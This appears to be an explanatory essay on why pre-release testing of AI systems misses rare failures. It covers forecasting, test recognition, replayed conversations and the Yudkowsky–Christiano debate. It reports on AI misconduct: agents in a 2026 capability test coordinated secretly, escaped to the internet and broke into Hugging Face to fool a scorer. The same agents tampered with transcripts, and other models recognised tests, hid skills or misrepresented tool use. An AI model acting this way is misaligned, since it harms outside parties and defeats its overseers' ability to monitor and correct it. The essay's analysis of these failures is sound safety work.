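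Testing easily catches common failures. A model that fails on one request in a hundred will almost certainly fail at least once in 10,000 requests. Failures that are both rare and serious are harder to catch. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while models in public use handle billions a day.

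People also tend to expect too much from a clean record. Suppose a tester has no idea of the failure rate and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n tests without a failure, the probability that the next n will also be free of failures is (n + 1)/(2n + 1). After 10,000 clean tests, the probability that the next 10,000 will all be clean is therefore only about one half.

Aircraft engineers found long before language models existed that some failures are too rare to measure by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight-control program that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this limit would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would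 shorten the expected wait to 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could reach the target by fixing faults as they found them. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six repairs. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target. The remaining faults take longer to appear as a program improves, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of running time.

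Littlewood, another specialist in software reliability, likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" claims about reliability can be justified scientifically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate with statistical tests. The same paper cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini on this limit. Engineers who need such reliability have to add other evidence, such as an analysis of the design, which is hard to supply for a program produced by training.

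Developers of language models do have the advantage of being able to run thousands of copies at once fairly cheaply. But a person or program also has to judge each output, and Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes longer than producing it. Retraining also changes the model slightly, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

Jones and colleagues get more information out of a small test by measuring how close each request came to producing the bad behaviour. A model picks its tokens partly at random, so a request that it refuses 999 times may succeed on the thousandth. The researchers call the chance that a request produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. This probability can be much higher for some requests than for others, even when the model refuses all hundred requests in a test.

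Suppose each request has some probability of producing a particular failure, and let Q(n) be roughly the highest such probability expected among n requests. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to fall as a power of n. In an invented example, the worst of 100 requests has a probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in ten thousand. In natural logarithms, −log Q has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If each further tenfold increase in requests reduces it by another third, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. The developer can thus forecast the failure even if it never occurred during the test.

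They tried this on Claude models with requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. In a second experiment, they gave a model different roles, such as health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast probabilities were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points on questions where the bad answer had not been the more likely one for any role in the small test, which is where developers most need a forecast.

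An estimate that may be off by a factor of ten is crude, but it is far more useful than an upper bound that doesn't rule out zero. The method assumes that the test requests and the real ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the sources differ, and they note that people trying to misuse a model will adapt their requests to it. They also checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test. Finally, someone has to name the bad behaviour before measuring how close a model comes to it.

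### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

A test score is only a lower bound on what a system can do, because testers may have failed to bring out an ability. Other people may later get a higher score by using better methods.

A model's test score can change greatly with the wording of the prompt or the tools it is given, even when its parameters stay the same. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic word problems, and the score of one GPT-3 model rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. In 2024 John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on the original SWE-bench, a larger set of programming problems than the "Verified" one. It solved 1.3% when it received relevant files as text and had to answer in one go, and 12.5% when it had commands for searching, editing and running the code.

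Fine-tuning can recover abilities that a model doesn't show at all. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to hide certain skills and imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often brought the skills back without the password. Testers can use the same method before release if they have examples of the skill.

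A developer can't derive a general correction to test scores from these gains. The sentence that helped so much with arithmetic helped little with common-sense questions. Today's models also reason in writing by default, so their scores already include that gain, and nobody knows how large the next one will be. A cautious company can test the model with more time and better tools than customers will have, and count tasks the model almost completes as successes. But it has to guess how much margin it needs, because that depends on what people invent after the test.

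### Tests that a model can recognise

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software deliberately written to recognise an emissions test and cut exhaust fumes until the test ended. A language model might come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because training rewards it for doing well on tasks that look like tests.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how well OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. They compared real ChatGPT conversations with several standard tests and with replays, in which a model writes a new answer to a message a user sent to an earlier model.

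| GPT-5.2 | Real conversations | Replays | Tests for scheming | SWE-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels the transcript a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Writes in its reasoning that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 0% |
| Reasons about how people oversee or score it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 29.1% |

The tests for scheming look for a model that secretly works against its instructions. For the first row, a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and judged whether it came from a test. It relied mostly on crude clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. GPT-5.2 labeled nearly every test correctly when asked, but while taking the scheming tests, it wrote about an alignment test unprompted in only about a quarter of them. It may have considered the possibility more often than that, because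 a model can take something into account without writing it down.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Williams and colleagues found evidence that suggests it sometimes does. Their automatic judge concluded more often in alignment tests than in replays that thoughts about testing had influenced the model's decisions. When they do, a good score is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The figures are for a model from late 2025, and the last two rows of the table depend on readable reasoning. GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, so a low figure for Astra would be less reassuring than the same figure for GPT-5.2.

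### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) proposes using replayed conversations to forecast how a new model will behave, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. The company takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes personal details, cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and searches them for new kinds. If 15 replies in 100,000 contain a lie about using a tool, the company forecasts the same rate in real use. After release, it grades real replies in the same way to see how accurate the forecast was.

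Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about tools. They first registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They did not look at the real results until the next day, so they made the published forecasts without knowing the outcome.

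The replays correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for an older test made up of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. This comparison covers only kinds of forbidden content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. With the other kinds of misbehaviour included, the replays were right 84% of the time. Their advantage over the older test makes sense, because prompts chosen for past failures are a poor sample of what people normally ask, but its size is uncertain with only 13 cases.

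The replays did less well when compared with simply assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. Their predictions were closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but they were not more accurate on average. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays were closer in 8 of 11 cases. Developers care most about those changes, but they don't know beforehand which rates will change that much.

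OpenAI gives the median error across the releases as a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The worst error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, rather than to changes in what users asked. Those differences may be fixable. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 let them separate the two kinds of error, and they estimate that with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

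Replays can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and researchers later showed that an automatic search of the replays would have found it before release. This is only one success, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search.

OpenAI doesn't expect replaying old conversations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of turning up in a million replays. Old conversations also contain only what people asked an older model to do. If a new model is good enough to run a company's accounts, customers will start asking it to, and no replay will include those requests. The grader can also miss misbehaviour, especially deception that leaves no trace in the model's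 written reasoning. A replay normally covers a single reply, so it may miss problems that build up over hundreds of steps.

Agents are especially hard to replay because their commands have effects. Running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools, with access to the original transcript, a copy of the code and records of past commands. They tested this on internal coding work at OpenAI. A judge model was given pairs of real and simulated runs and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time at first and 49.5% after these improvements, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a simulated server probably won't have the same unknown security holes as the real one, so an agent that would exploit such a hole in real use might look harmless in the simulation.

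Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's private data. That is accurate enough to be useful for ordinary chat, but conversations from that period include few of the long tasks people now give to agents.

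### Tasks and abilities missing from the test

METR's suite for measuring time horizons has 228 tasks. Only five would take a skilled person 16 hours or more, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. If a model completes three of the five, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. If it completes all five, the rate could still be as low as 55%, since a model that succeeds 55% of the time has a 5% chance of five successes in a row.

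Test suites become less informative as models improve. A suite can measure a model's ability quite precisely if the model fails most tasks that take a few hours, but give very little information about the limits of a model that finishes nearly all of them. Longer tasks also cost more to write and to try out on skilled people. A company that wants to know whether its model could manage a month-long project has to extrapolate from shorter ones, but the longer project may require abilities that short tasks don't, such as noticing in the third week that the first week's plan was wrong.

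Adding tasks helps only with abilities that somebody has thought of. An open-ended search, like OpenAI's search through replays, can find some others. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 cases, and their search of real conversations found none. Such a search can find a behaviour only if it occurs in the sample and the searcher recognises it as a problem, so it will miss an ability that needs an opportunity the sample doesn't contain.

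In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents were meant to work alone, but they had an opportunity to find one another, organise themselves into teams and break into another company. OpenAI was not measuring whether they could do this.

### The test that became an attack

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company runs such tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they will need. It therefore gave the agents fewer safeguards than its public products have. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says the company also gave some of them far more room for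 reasoning than customers get. Both choices are reasonable if the aim is to find out what a model can do at its best.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. The tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and some of these may have no solution. But from 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks left messages for one another through a shared part of OpenAI's systems, and they found a way onto the internet. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data.

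METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates in a summary that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the rest.

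OpenAI took about a week to find out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July one of OpenAI's security monitors flagged unusual activity involving credentials for its internal systems, which was something the agents had done after the attack. On 20 July investigators connected this activity with the break-in, and OpenAI made its role public the next day.

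Agents had been leaving messages for one another during training since May, and late that month an internal team noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy agent activity brought down the shared service. The security staff who rebuilt it wiped the messages, apparently without realising how agents had been using them, and the tests resumed. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that unauthorised communication, and probing of the systems around a task, had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The company therefore already had some evidence of how the model tended to behave before the ExploitGym runs, but the people who decided to continue didn't know what it meant.

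The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Early reports said that they wanted to steal the answers, but METR concluded that they had no need to, because within hours of finding one another they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had inferred from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scoring program would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

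Anyone who knew how often models cheat on tests could have predicted that some agents would cheat on this one. It would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of them would attack an outside company because of a mistaken belief about how OpenAI scored the test. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task, but joined in anyway. They knew it was wrong, so they would probably have passed a test of whether they understood the rules.

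The incident also showed that testing agents in isolation would have underestimated what they could do as a group. METR found that agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, partly because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The test records were not entirely reliable either, since agents had tampered with small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. Greenblatt adds that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

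METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied events from 7 to 13 July. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read much of them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it disclosed any omission that was important to the conclusions. METR did not investigate whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate. Its finding about motive rests mostly on the written reasoning of the agents it investigated, but the finding also fits what those agents did, because they kept going for days after they had the flags.

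The difference between testing a model and using it didn't matter in practice to Hugging Face. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the incident to an aeroplane crashing during a test flight and hitting people who weren't on board. To learn what a model can do at its best, testers remove its safeguards and give it time, tools and difficult goals, which makes an escape more dangerous. They can reduce the danger by isolating the model more completely or simulating its surroundings, but the test then resembles real use less. They also have to decide how strong the barriers should be before they know how capable the model is.

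There have been other incidents like this attack. A day before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. The company withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and put it back into internal use. Transformer notes that OpenAI disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has described agents escaping from their test environments to cheat. The article adds that METR has itself documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

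American state laws require little of companies before release. California's SB 53, the only one in force when Transformer wrote, requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send regular reports to a state office. It sets no minimum standard for the safeguards, and the reports can stay private. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but not whether the plan is any good. One expert quoted by Transformer thinks the Hugging Face attack would not count as a reportable incident under these laws. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. The aim would be to establish why the agents acted as they did and how their training led to it.

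## The argument that there is only one chance

A company that catches its model cheating can change the scoring and train the model again. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that learning from failure this way will stop working once a system is capable enough, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to train the next one. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI intelligent enough that it would kill everybody if it were misaligned.

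Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeated the argument for the general public in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Adler's review, which has the same title, quotes the passage in which they call "the gap between before and after" the central difficulty. Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop engineers from changing its goals. After it, an attempt to kill everyone would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it.

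Written out, the argument runs:

1. Somebody will eventually run an AI system that could do irreversible harm to humanity if it tried.
2. All the evidence about safety that people have by then will come from systems that could not.
3. Good behaviour in systems that lack this power is not a reliable guide to behaviour in a system that has it.
4. The first use of such a system is therefore also the first real test of whether it is safe.
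5. Complex engineering seldom works at its first real test.
6. If this test fails, nobody will be able to try again.

Yudkowsky thinks people would work out how to build a safe superintelligence if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He would accept even a system that carried out some enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

The six statements alone don't show that failure would be catastrophic. A rocket that fails its first real test usually crashes, but an AI that fails to turn out as its makers intended might only be odd or unhelpful. To conclude that failure would lead to extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares need three more claims, which Adler sets out: today's methods would give a superintelligence goals that nobody intended, it could achieve those goals better without people, and it would be able to get rid of them. The second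 claim rests on the idea that people use resources the system could use, and that they might build a rival to it. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier complains that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises. Adler isn't certain of the three claims either, but he thinks even a 1% or 2% chance of everyone dying would be outlandish to tolerate.

### Whether such a moment will come

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that critical tries are common. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water makes one, because if the water contains a deadly poison, the drinker won't learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely. So being unable to learn from a fatal failure doesn't make the failure likely.

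Carlsmith thinks the important moment is the first time an AI would succeed if it tried to take over, so that people have to rely on its motives. He calls this ability to take over a decisive strategic advantage. A single AI agent might have it, or a group of agents that can coordinate. Agents that don't coordinate might also have it collectively, if enough of them sought power separately before people could deal with each one. For example, if a second agent escapes six months after the first, people may have contained the first by then, but they would have much less chance of doing so if the escapes came a few days apart.

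Carlsmith believes that people could prevent any single agent from reaching this position. They would need to keep power widely spread and keep improving their defences, so that the rest of the world could always stop any one system. But the best defence against a superintelligent hacker is probably another superintelligent system. A world that protects itself this way may end up with a group of agents that could take over together, even though none could do so alone. Cutting off communication between the agents would help, but he expects this to be difficult with highly superintelligent ones.

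Other critics object that people will build a long series of systems before AI is more powerful than humanity, so the fatal system would be the last of many tries, not the first. That is a fair complaint about the word "first", but it is less reassuring than it sounds. People may not know which system in the series is the first that could defeat humanity, and success with that one doesn't guarantee success with a stronger one a year later.

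Some people doubt that any AI could do harm on this scale. Adler quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who agrees that an AI will probably escape from a laboratory at some point, spread across the internet like a virus and do significant damage, but doubts that being very intelligent gives a system enough power to cause extinction. Yudkowsky usually answers with a scenario in which an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins from them, then persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins assemble into a tiny factory, which builds self-replicating machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment. He regards this as a lower limit on what a superintelligence could do.

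Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, finds the scenario unlikely for a different reason. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that weaker systems will exist before any AI can overpower people with nanotechnology, and that by then they will either have killed people in more boring ways or have transformed human research, including safety research. He still thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and permanently disempower humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. His main disagreement with Yudkowsky is over how much people can learn beforehand.

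### Whether earlier evidence carries over

Engineers can't train a system on lethal actions, because they can't let it kill its operators and then correct it. They have to train it in situations where it can't do great harm and hope it still behaves well in situations where it can. Yudkowsky calls this a leap across a big "distributional shift", meaning a change from the kind of situation a model was trained on to a different kind.

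Yudkowsky also argues that some problems can't appear early. A system with no chance of defeating its makers never has to decide whether to do so. Engineers can stage a situation in which it seems to have that chance, but he expects training on such situations to produce shallow fixes that fail in a much more intelligent system.

Suppose a bookkeeper has handled petty cash honestly for ten years, with an auditor counting it every night. Her record is some evidence that she is honest. It is weaker evidence about what she will do when she has sole control of the company's main account and nobody is checking, because a patient thief would have the same record. The problem is worse with an AI, because training rewards whatever looks honest to the people scoring it.

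According to Christiano, Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. Christiano accepts that people have to get the first critical try right, but he rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He argues that researchers can build and study small models of alignment failures, and can even study deception in advance. Yudkowsky expects deception to hide the problems that come after it. Christiano replies that this hardly changes the odds, because if researchers fail to solve deception, everyone dies regardless of the later problems, and if they do solve it, they can study those problems without deception hiding them.

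Christiano also denies that training will involve a large jump in ability. Developers train systems continuously as their intelligence increases, so each system differs only a little from the one before. Because training rewards impressive results, it works against systems that hide their abilities while waiting for an opportunity. People should therefore see an AI do something slightly less impressive before one can design molecular machines.

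This is persuasive about abilities, but much less so about behaviour. Suppose a misaligned system will try to escape only if its chance of success is above 90%. Over several versions its chance rises from 10% to 40% to 80%, and it makes no attempt. At the next version the chance reaches 92%, and it tries. Its behaviour has changed suddenly even though its ability improved gradually. A less patient system would have tried at 40% and probably been caught, which would have warned people. So Christiano's optimism depends partly on misaligned systems being impatient, or on researchers being able to detect a patient one by other means.

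Gradual improvement might also end in a jump. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that AI could improve predictably until developers find a way to generate much better training data, as game-playing programs do when they play against themselves. That discovery might be enough to produce a system that can do research on its own, and progress could then be hard to stop before superintelligence.

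Scott Alexander, who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume a sudden jump without justifying it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he criticises the story at the centre of their book, in which a company runs an AI called Sable on all its chips at once. A new technique makes Sable far more intelligent when it has more chips, and it begins to plot within that single run. Alexander objects that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have invented this technique to get the sudden change they expected. In *AI 2027*, an AI gradually becomes misaligned during internal testing, its makers release it for the usual commercial reasons, and people hand it control of the economy bit by bit. That story ends badly too. Alexander suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to waste any extra time they get.

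OpenAI has long defended early release as a way of learning. When it held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, it thought of powerful AI as arriving in a single leap, and believed the only way to prepare was to treat existing systems with more caution than they seemed to need. By 2025 it saw powerful AI as a series of increasingly useful systems, and argued that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Use does reveal things that tests miss, but people can learn this way only from failures they survive. Early release to the public also does nothing about harm that a model could do inside the company before its release.

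If smaller failures come first, developers might be able to detect a dangerous system and switch it off before it escapes. Adler replies that the detection scheme would then have to work on the first try that matters. He is torn about this, because adding safeguards should make a system more robust. It probably does, because engineers can test a detector hundreds of times on weaker models they have trained to misbehave, and improve it whenever it misses one. They would then be uncertain only about whether the detector still works on a model that is better at hiding.

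### The incidents of 2026

Both sides can cite the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Christiano expected weaker systems to fail first, in ways people could learn from, and that happened. The agents did limited damage and left a written record that investigators could study.

Yudkowsky had predicted that new options would bring new behaviour, and that problems might return after a first patch. An agent working alone on an impossible task can only fail or look for a way to cheat, but agents that could talk to one another and reach the internet could also attack together. Staff wiped the agents' messages while repairing the shared service, but messages soon reappeared.

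However, OpenAI already had evidence of the underlying behaviour from training. The agents' tendencies there carried over to the test quite well, and became more serious because the agents had more opportunity to act on them. The company failed to recognise what the evidence meant, which fits Christiano's diagnosis better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano wrote that developers can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder for science.

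The incident is weak evidence about a system that could overpower humanity, because none of the agents had a realistic option of doing so. A system that waited for a better moment would have produced no incident, so the failures that people discover will tend to come from systems that act too early. Many clumsy escapes would show that some systems act too early, but not that all of them do.

Claude Mythos Preview is a milder example of why short tests can mislead. It passed a 24-hour review, and its most worrying conduct came afterwards. In both cases people could still correct the mistake, so these incidents are evidence against the claim that nothing useful happens before the critical try. It is less clear whether the corrections will last. If engineers block the route that a group of agents used without finding out why the agents attacked, they may leave the cause in place.

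### Machines that had to work first time

Much of Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence that complex engineering seldom works the first time comes from space missions. Adler gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which seems to have crashed in 1999. Engineers can only approximate the conditions of a Mars landing before a spacecraft gets there. The loss cost more than a hundred million dollars, but NASA could build another lander.

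Carlsmith's counterexample is the first Moon landing, which succeeded. He explains that engineers manage first attempts like this by working in settings that resemble the real one but where failure does less harm. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew the same kind of lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and came back, so only the last part of the journey was new. Developers can likewise rehearse much of what an advanced AI will do, but not the part in which the system really could take over, because a rehearsal is safe only if the system can't take over during it.

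Two nuclear tests show what makes a first attempt safe. Before the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. If the heat made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy released might make more nuclei fuse in the surrounding air, until the reaction spread around the world. They could not rely on a trial to find out, because if the atmosphere had caught fire, nobody would have survived to try again.

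The physicists compared the energy that fusion would add to a hot region of air with the energy that the region would lose as radiation. The fire could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen fused as readily as possible, and even then the losses were at least 1.6 times the gains at every temperature. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

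They were right, but the same group of scientists had little idea how big the explosion would be. Their guesses in a betting pool on the Trinity test ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT, and the actual yield was about 20,000 tons. They could rule out the catastrophe without predicting the yield because they only needed to know which of two quantities was larger.

Castle Bravo, which the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, went much worse. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. Lithium-6 produces tritium, a fuel for fusion, when a neutron hits it. The designers assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, would contribute almost nothing. But very fast neutrons break lithium-7 apart, which also produces tritium. The extra tritium caused more fusion, which released more neutrons, which split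 more of the bomb's uranium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died later that year.

By then American physicists had been exploding nuclear weapons for almost nine years. They had tested a large hydrogen bomb in 1952, but it ran on liquid deuterium and contained no lithium fuel, so its success couldn't reveal the mistake. The earlier evidence did not apply to the new bomb, even though the laws of physics had stayed the same and a bomb cannot deceive its testers.

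The physicists at Trinity could define the danger, knew what quantity determined whether it would happen, and could apply nuclear measurements from small experiments to large explosions. Reactor builders had the same advantages. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's group assembled the first reactor in layers, counted neutrons as they went, and predicted which layer would make the chain reaction self-sustaining. A reactor runs out of control if each generation of neutrons is larger than the last by more than a known margin. Adler contrasts this with AI, where nobody knows how capable a system has to be before it is immensely dangerous, and people have only what Yudkowsky and Soares call "folk theories" about when it will behave dangerously.

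AI developers therefore can't do a calculation like the one for Trinity. They have a curve for loss, but no equation relates a loss of 0.70 to the chance that a model will attack someone. They come closest with containment, where an engineer can sometimes prove that a program has no access to a network. But the proof holds only if the engineer has listed every route out, and the engineer could miss one, as the designers of Castle Bravo missed a reaction.

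### When the safety argument may itself be wrong

Suppose a report concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that this is really the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The chance that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

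The report supplies only P(X | A), which is one in a billion. Suppose the argument looks solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe still has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

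A smaller estimate in the report would barely lower the total risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even with that estimate, the total risk would still be one in a million under the same assumptions about flaws.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if there is a flaw | Total risk |
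| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 97% | 20% | 5% | 79% |

The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if they all checked as carefully as the best do, and a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though the sums are simple and a life may depend on them. Some errors stay hidden until conditions change. A standard search program in the Java programming language worked for nine years before anyone found a fault that appears only with very long lists.

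Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of a flaw in an argument by breaking it into its theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 99%, and the calculations 99.5%, the whole argument is sound with probability 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.995, or 98.4%. In the case of Castle Bravo, the flaw was in the designers' model, which left out a lithium-7 reaction that nuclear theory allowed for.

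A second argument can reduce the problem if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if both assume, say, that the model's written reasoning matches its actual reasoning, they can both be wrong for the same reason.

Extra uncertainty raises the estimate only when the original figure is very low. Ord and colleagues note that it lowers a very high one, so the formula also applies to Yudkowsky's argument. Alexander estimates that MIRI puts the probability of extinction at around 95% to 99%. The last row of the table uses 97% and adds an invented 20% chance that the argument is flawed, with a 5% risk of extinction if it is. The total falls to 79%, which is a significant drop but still a very high risk.

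*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that this reasoning would forbid almost anything, since somebody can always imagine a small chance of an enormous disaster. It replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. Alexander, who calls himself a moderate, gives a figure below 25%. With estimates like these, the formula adds little to the case for worrying about AI. It is more useful against a developer who claims that its own system is extremely safe.

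### Proposals for a brake

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race. As Alexander describes their plan, leading countries would sign a treaty banning further AI progress and inspect anyone who collects a large number of the chips used for training. A person without a licence might be allowed fewer than ten. The treaty would also ban research that makes training more efficient, and its members would bomb the data centres of a state that refused to comply, even if that state threatened nuclear war. The halt would be temporary but would last decades. This is a proportionate response if the one-chance argument is right, but it is much harder to justify if the risk is 10%. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill objects that a halt would make humanity depend more on a single measure than trying many at once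 would.

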